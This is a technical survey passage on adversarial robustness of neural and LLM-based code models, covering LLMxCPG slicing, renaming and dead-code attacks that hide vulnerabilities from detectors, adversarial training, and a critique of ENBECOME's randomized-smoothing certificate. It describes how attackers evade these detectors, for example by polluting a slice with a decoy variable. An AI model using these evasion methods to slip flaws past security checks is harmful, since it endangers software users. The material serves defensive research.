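*LLMxCPG*, the 2025 system for detecting vulnerabilities, applies the idea of a smaller input to language models. It uses a code property graph to decide which code to remove before the model reads the rest, so the model itself does not have to work on a graph. The graph combines the syntax tree with edges for the order in which statements can run and for how they depend on one another.

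One language model with 32 billion parameters reads the code and writes a query for the graph. The query looks for a path from a source, such as a length supplied from outside the program, to a sink, such as a call that writes that many bytes. Joern, a program analysis tool, runs the query, finds the other variables on the lines along the path, and collects all the code that can influence the path or those variables. A second model of the same size reads the resulting slice and classifies it as vulnerable or safe.

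One Linux driver checked a frame's length against a buffer's size but then wrote that length plus an offset. Slicing reduced the function from 85 lines to 18 but kept the length, the check and the write. Across four datasets, slicing removed between 68% and 91% of the code.

Without slicing, the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 67.6% on FormAI, a set of programs written by language models, and from 72.5% to 48.8% on PrimeVul. On SVEN, which pairs vulnerable code with safe versions, it fell from 60.2% to 50.8%. The comparison favours slicing because the developers had fine-tuned the classifier on slices rather than whole functions. A fairer test would fine-tune a second classifier on whole functions.

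Slicing can also remove code needed to detect a vulnerability. Three security experts examined the queries behind 25 wrong classifications. In 40% of them, the query targeted a different type of vulnerability, and in another 32% it missed code needed to recognize the flaw. The query was right in the remaining 28%. Joern's own scanner, which uses a fixed set of queries to find known dangerous functions, detected none of the vulnerable samples among the 50 the experts studied, because developers often wrap such functions in their own.

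### Does slicing make the detector robust?

The developers tested four of Risse and Böhme's transformations. Removing comments had no effect, because slices contain none. The next table shows the results for the other three. Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector flagged.

| Dataset and number of samples | Measure | Unmodified | Parameters renamed | Dead code added | Code moved to a new function |
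|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI, 383 | accuracy | 81.5% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 83.6% |
| FormAI, 383 | recall | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| PrimeVul, 80 | accuracy | 72.5% | 73.8% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
| PrimeVul, 80 | recall | 45.0% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| SVEN, 518 | accuracy | 60.2% | 55.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| SVEN, 518 | recall | 95.3% | 69.8% | 62.8% | 86.8% |

The detector was stable on FormAI, though it had trained on other programs from that dataset, which may have helped. The PrimeVul results are too uncertain to support firm conclusions, since a single function changes recall by 2.5 points. On PrimeVul, precision fell and recall rose only when the code moved to a new function.

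The detector looks less robust on SVEN, which it had not trained on. Accuracy changed by only about 5% on average in relative terms, but dead code lowered recall from 95.3% to 62.8%, so the detector missed about another third of the vulnerable samples. Someone trying to hide a flaw would care only about that loss. Accuracy still rose slightly with dead code because the detector also raised fewer false alarms. It had plenty of room to improve there, since it had originally flagged roughly three-quarters of the safe samples.

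These tests provide little evidence about slicing itself, because the developers altered the slices and not the original code. If they had inserted dead code before slicing, Joern might have removed most of it, and the detector might have done better. But changing the original code could also have misled the model that writes the queries, which the developers never tested on altered code. They also tested no other detector on the altered code, did not search for the most harmful changes, and did not use adversarial training.

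An attacker who knows about the slicing could try to get misleading code into the slice. The statement `len = len + 0 * decoy` doesn't change `len`, but a slice that keeps everything `len` depends on would include `decoy` and the code that computes it. Similarly, refining a graph protects a prediction only from changes to the parts that the network no longer reads. The remaining input needs another defence, and adversarial training on code that is altered and then sliced would be a natural one to try.

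Newer systems choose the code in other ways. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that one trained query model can't cover all the kinds of vulnerability, so it starts from suspicious places in the code and slices the graph around them as needed. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) gives a language model ready-made tools for slicing and following data, so it doesn't have to write queries. With these tools, a model found a previously unreported buffer overflow in libtiff, an image library. That is good evidence that narrowing the input helps find flaws in large codebases, but none of the paper's three use cases involves code altered to mislead the model.

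*Representation Matters* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that the type-inference study lacked. It gives a language model different program graphs, alone and in combination, and measures how much each graph lengthens the prompt. Attacking the model under each condition would show whether any graph makes it harder to mislead.

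## When a safety claim needs a proof and not only adversarial training

Adversarial training can support the claim that a particular search found no way to mislead a model (empirical robustness), but a guarantee has to show that no way exists within a stated set of changes (certified robustness). For models of source code, an exact guarantee against renaming is available if the model can work without variable names. ENBECOME (March 2026) tries to certify models that do read names. It greatly lowers attack success rates, but its proof doesn't match the method.

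### What 1,300 failed attempts establish

Bielik and Vechev tested each sample with 1,300 random modifications. If a share $p$ of all modifications drawn in this way fools the model, the chance that all 1,300 attempts fail is $(1-p)^{1300}$. That chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1300} \approx 0.0023$$

If no attempt succeeds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.23% of modifications drawn the same way fool the model on that sample. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million attempts per sample.

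The limit applies only to changes drawn the same way as those in the test. Bielik and Vechev tried 1,000 renamings and 300 structural changes, and for structural changes alone the limit is looser, at 1%. The test gives no limit for changes that their program never generates.

Even if at most 0.23% of modifications are harmful, a variable that can take any of 15,000 names could have up to 34 harmful ones, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker can also make more attempts than the tester did. Suppose one modification in 10,000 fools the model. A test with 1,300 random attempts would find no harmful modification 88% of the time, but an attacker who makes 30,000 would find one 95% of the time.

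Attackers can use a model's gradients to choose renamings instead of picking them at random. Yefet and colleagues tested both attacks on code2vec with the same number of attempts. The model kept its correct answer on 34.1% of the methods under random renaming and on 6.0% under the gradient-based attack.

### When adversarial training is enough

Adversarial training may be enough when the changes to the code come from ordinary editing, a person reviews the output and a mistake does little harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that explains in English what a piece of code does. A developer new to a project shouldn't get completely different explanations for similar code, but one odd explanation wastes only a few minutes. The relevant measure in such cases is the average error rate, which a test can estimate well if its edits resemble the ones programmers make.

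Malware detection is the opposite case, because a malware author who has a copy of the detector can try thousands of variants in private and release only one that passes. That variant can then infect many machines. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) names malware detection and bug repair as uses that need more consistent models than most.

Whether a vulnerability detector needs a proof depends on who might have written the code it scans. Adversarial training could be enough for a company that scans its own code, because the company is looking for honest mistakes, and reviewers and other tools may catch what the model misses. The same detector may not be good enough for an open-source project that accepts code from strangers, because someone may have disguised a flaw on purpose, a danger that both Li and colleagues and *LLMxCPG* point out.

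Adversarial training is also weak evidence of safety when an attacker can use kinds of change that were absent from training, because the robustness gains often don't carry over to them. A proof covers every change in its stated set, including those no search has tried, but it doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the attacker's changes may fall outside that set.

### Trying every renaming, or removing the names

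The simplest proof is to run the model on every allowed variant of the program. Bielik and Vechev note that this becomes possible for some predictions after representation refinement removes most of the program from the model's input. If the prediction depends on one variable with 1,000 possible names, 1,000 runs show, with no probability of error, whether any of those names changes the prediction.

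Two variables need about a million runs, which take about four hours at 0.015 seconds per run. Three variables need about a billion runs, which take almost six months. Structural changes are even harder to cover because their number is unlimited. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), a study of models that compare compiled programs, likewise calls it infeasible to generate every variant.

If a model's input replaces every variable name with the same placeholder, renaming variables cannot affect its output, so no test runs are needed to show that it is robust to renaming. Yefet and colleagues compared this approach with adversarial training on code2vec. Their test set contained only methods that the original model named correctly, so that model's F1 score starts at 100.

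| Defence | F1 on unmodified code | Robustness to renaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% |
| Names removed from the input of the trained model | 80.0 | 100% |
| Names removed before training | 90.4 | 100% |

Adversarial training left almost a third of the correct answers open to attack. Removing the names before training stopped these attacks completely but lowered F1 by another 4.6 points. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on the task. Names help a model name a method, but vulnerability detectors may need them less. When Li and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, the detectors they tested lost little performance on average but missed more vulnerabilities.

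### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is designed to cover all variants in one pass through the network. It replaces each number in the input with a range and calculates the range that each later number can take. For example, if $a$ lies between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1, then $2a - b$ lies between 1 and 4. At the end, the method compares the scores of the possible answers. If the lowest possible score of the right answer is higher than the highest possible score of every other answer, no input within the ranges can change the prediction.

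The ranges are often much wider than necessary because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $a - a$ is always 0, but the method returns a range from −1 to 1. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer until the ranges for different answers overlap and the proof fails, even for a robust model.

Renaming makes the problem harder because a variable can have almost any name, so its range has to contain the vectors of thousands of names. In ordinary language, an attacker might choose among only a few dozen synonyms for a word. The basic method would also let each occurrence of a variable take a different name, which no valid renaming does.

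Large networks are another obstacle. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) write in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* that defences based on this method are hard to scale to BERT, the language model whose design CodeBERT follows. Bielik and Vechev considered applying the method to their type-inference networks but left this as an open problem.

### Randomized smoothing

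Randomized smoothing avoids these difficulties by treating the network as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. The proof applies to the result of the vote, not to the original model's answer. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), smoothing scales to large networks much better than formal verification, but it typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input.

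The version most relevant to code is in Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). They randomly hide most of an image's pixels in each copy. Zeng and colleagues do the same with the words in a text, and the argument would work equally well for the names in a program.

Suppose a program has $h$ identifiers. Each copy shows $k$ of them, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a placeholder. An attacker then renames $r$ identifiers. If a copy shows none of the renamed identifiers, it looks exactly the same whether it comes from the original program or the attacked one, so the model's vote is the same too. Votes can change only in copies that show at least one renamed identifier. The share of such copies is

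$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

The attack can therefore lower the share of votes for the right answer by at most $\Delta$. If that share is $p$ before the attack and $p - \Delta$ is more than one half, the right answer keeps its majority. The largest $r$ for which this holds is the program's certified radius.

With ten identifiers and one visible in each copy, renaming two of them affects 20% of the copies. A correct answer with 93% of the votes would keep at least 73%. If each copy showed three identifiers, the same attack would affect 53% of the copies, too many to certify any answer against two renamings. Hiding more names gives a larger certified radius but leaves the model less information for its prediction.

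A large input has too many possible copies to count every vote, so the method estimates $p$ from a sample. If the model is right on all 100 of 100 copies, $p$ is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence. For the program with ten identifiers and one visible, the radius is then 4, because $0.933 - 0.4$ is more than one half and $0.933 - 0.5$ is not. If the model is right on only 90 of the 100 copies, the radius is 2.

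Levine and Feizi certified more than half of their test images of handwritten digits against any change to eight of the 784 pixels. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of their test news texts against any change to five words. A related method, *SAFER* (2020), covers only replacements from a list of synonyms, and Zeng and colleagues object that a defender can't know which list an attacker will use. This objection is even stronger for variable names.

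### How ENBECOME works

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* applies smoothing to models of code. Its method, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program and randomly selects about 90% of the identifiers in each. It then inserts, replaces or deletes characters in the selected names, so `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. It changes every occurrence of a name in the same way, so the program should still compile and behave as before. The final prediction is the model's most frequent answer over the 100 copies.

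The vote relies on adversarial examples being fragile. An attacker picks a name because it misleads the model, and changing a few of its letters often removes the effect. ENBECOME needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

The table shows attack success rates against CodeBERT in defect detection, and for RoPGen and SPACE, the two training-based defences in the comparison. CODA is an attack that also changes the code's structure.

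| Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming search of Zhang and colleagues | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Average | 42.43% | 21.77% | 27.29% | 9.74% |

In the paper's results, accuracy rose from 61.86% to 62.15% with the defence, although the abstract describes this 0.29-point change as a drop. Approximate robustness (accuracy times the share of failed attacks) rose from 36% to 56%, a large gain for a method that involves no training. However, the paper doesn't describe a new search for attacks against the smoothed model, and an attacker who knew about the vote could look for names that still mislead the model after a few letters change.

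To certify a program, ENBECOME estimates a lower limit $\underline{g}$ and an upper limit $\overline{g}$ for the share of copies on which the model is right. It then raises $r$ one step at a time for as long as

$$\underline{g} - \beta\,\overline{g} > 0.5, \qquad \beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

This condition is nearly the same as the one in the masking argument, except that ENBECOME multiplies the share of affected copies by $\overline{g}$. In defect detection, the average radius was 1.63 identifiers in programs that had 6.55 on average. In clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the average radius was 2.39 identifiers out of 8.20.

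The vote makes predictions much slower. ENBECOME takes 0.724 seconds per sample in defect detection, compared with 0.015 for SPACE. The paper lists another 1,328 seconds as preparation time, but this is spent generating the copies for the 1,000 test samples, so each new program adds about 1.3 seconds, for a total of about two seconds per sample. Checking 100,000 functions would take some 57 hours, whereas SPACE would need about an hour, including its training. ENBECOME is faster overall than SPACE only for fewer than about 1,100 functions, and faster than RoPGen, which trains for much longer, only for fewer than about 69,000. Running the copies on several machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

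### Gaps in the proof

The proof of ENBECOME's radius assumes that the selected identifiers are hidden, as in the work of Levine and Feizi, but the method only edits them. If an attacker renames `hex` to `color`, an edited copy of the original program might contain `hxe2`, while the matching copy of the renamed program contains `colr`. Because these inputs differ, the model may vote differently on them, so the proof's central step fails.

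An artificial example shows how badly the certificate can fail. Suppose a detector reports a flaw correctly unless the program contains a name longer than 20 characters, in which case it outputs "safe". A vulnerable function has ten identifiers of at most five characters each, so the detector is right on all 100 copies, and the formula gives a radius of 4. The attacker then renames one variable to a string of 40 characters. Editing a few of those characters still leaves the name longer than 20, so the detector outputs "safe" on practically every copy. One renaming has changed the vote, although the certificate was supposed to hold for up to four.

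The multiplication by $\overline{g}$ is a second problem. It would be valid if the model were right equally often on copies that show a renamed identifier and on copies that do not, but an attacker can choose the identifier that matters most. Suppose the right answer has 58% of the votes, and 10 of those 58 points come from copies that show one particular name. Renaming it can reduce the share to 48%, but ENBECOME's formula subtracts only 5.8 points and certifies the program. Zeng and colleagues use the same shortcut for text but present it as an approximation. They checked it by changing words chosen at random, which an attacker would not do. Levine and Feizi's original proof subtracts the whole of $\Delta$, which avoids this problem.

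The reported average radius also guarantees less than it seems to. The paper's abstract describes changes to no more than 1.63 identifiers as "provably ineffective", but each program has its own radius, and a program with a radius of 0 has no protection. The paper is inconsistent about whether a radius of $r$ covers $r$ changes or only fewer than $r$. If it covers only fewer than $r$, every certificate covers one fewer change.

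Finally, the proof covers the vote over all possible copies, but the deployed system counts only 100. If 51% of all possible copies give the right answer after an attack, the right answer will still fail to win a majority of the 100 about 46% of the time. Levine and Feizi deal with this by letting the classifier abstain when the vote is too close.

Hiding the selected names and subtracting all of $\Delta$ would fix the main argument. This would probably also require training the model on code with hidden names, since Levine and Feizi, like Zeng and colleagues, train their models on inputs with hidden parts. A model that performs well with 90% of the names hidden might do nearly as well with all of them hidden, and a single run would then be enough to guarantee that no renaming changes its prediction.

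### Is ENBECOME the first of its kind?

The paper's claim to be the first to establish certified robustness for neural models of code is too broad, even leaving aside the gaps in the proof. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues had a model that no renaming of variables could affect, although they did not call it certified. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2023) goes further and designs a network so that its prediction stays the same under a group of semantics-preserving transformations.

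Work on malware also predates ENBECOME. *RS-Del* (2023) classifies copies of a program file with random bytes deleted, takes a majority vote and certifies the result against a limited number of inserted, deleted and substituted bytes. Because it allows insertions, its certificate can cover a short piece of added dead code, which ENBECOME's cannot. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists several other detectors that use smoothing and adds one aimed at malware that rewrites its own code. ENBECOME may still be the first attempt to use smoothing to certify pre-trained models of source code against changes to identifiers.

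*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) applies smoothing to source code, but without a certificate. It uses smoothing to find and repair inputs for which a model's answer is probably wrong. Its method, CodeDenoise, renames random identifiers in several copies of a program. If the majority answer across these copies differs from the model's original answer, CodeDenoise treats the original as suspect. It then uses the model's attention weights to find the identifiers that contributed most to that answer, and a second model suggests replacements that fit the context.

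In one example, a model mistook a bubble sort for a selection sort because a variable was called `a1_selection`. Renaming it to `count` corrected the answer, but none of 20 random names did. Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of wrong predictions, compared with 9.55% for fine-tuning, and took an average of 0.48 seconds per input. These figures are empirical, and an attacker could get past CodeDenoise's first step with an adversarial example that is still misclassified in the same way when other names change.

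### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, even when the proof is sound. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but it does not show that the answer is right. For example, a detector that gives every program the same answer could be certified at any distance.

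Adversarial examples can also have certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed image classifier by the size of the region around the altered image in which the wrong answer is guaranteed. Similarly, someone could rename variables in a vulnerable function until the vote is "safe" by a wide margin, and the function would then have a certified radius around that wrong answer.

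Such a certificate still has some value. If the radius is 2, any program that differs in at most two names also gets the answer "safe", so a change of one or two names cannot have caused the verdict. But an attacker who writes the code can choose all the names from the start. With one visible identifier per copy, the masking argument cannot certify a change to half or more of the names, and tools that disguise code routinely rename all of them. ENBECOME's certificate also does not cover dead code or structural changes. Its good result against CODA is useful evidence about one attack, but it is not part of the proof.

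ENBECOME's results show that a poor model can have a large radius. StarCoder had a larger average radius than GraphCodeBERT, 1.74 compared with 1.43, although StarCoder's accuracy in defect detection was only 49.0%, no better than guessing. The algorithm also calculates a radius only if the vote matches the known correct label, which nobody has when new code is submitted to a detector.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the region where no successful change exists and search beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would be difficult with ENBECOME, because anyone who can query the model can calculate the radius.

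Cullen and colleagues also consider two objections to their argument. The first is that a partial guarantee still improves security. They agree that it can, but expect users to read "guaranteed" as complete protection and neglect other measures. The second is that certification is still a research tool for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that technical users also need those limits stated clearly, and that managers and customers will eventually rely on the same claims.

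The first reply is stronger when the certificate is used to evaluate a model rather than to approve a particular file. With a labelled test set, developers can report the share of programs that the model gets right and that are certified at a given radius, which Levine and Feizi call certified accuracy. This is a lower limit on robustness to the stated changes, while an attack gives an upper limit. The gap can be wide. For half of Levine and Feizi's digit images, the proof covered changes to at least eight pixels, but the attacks they tried had to change about 31.
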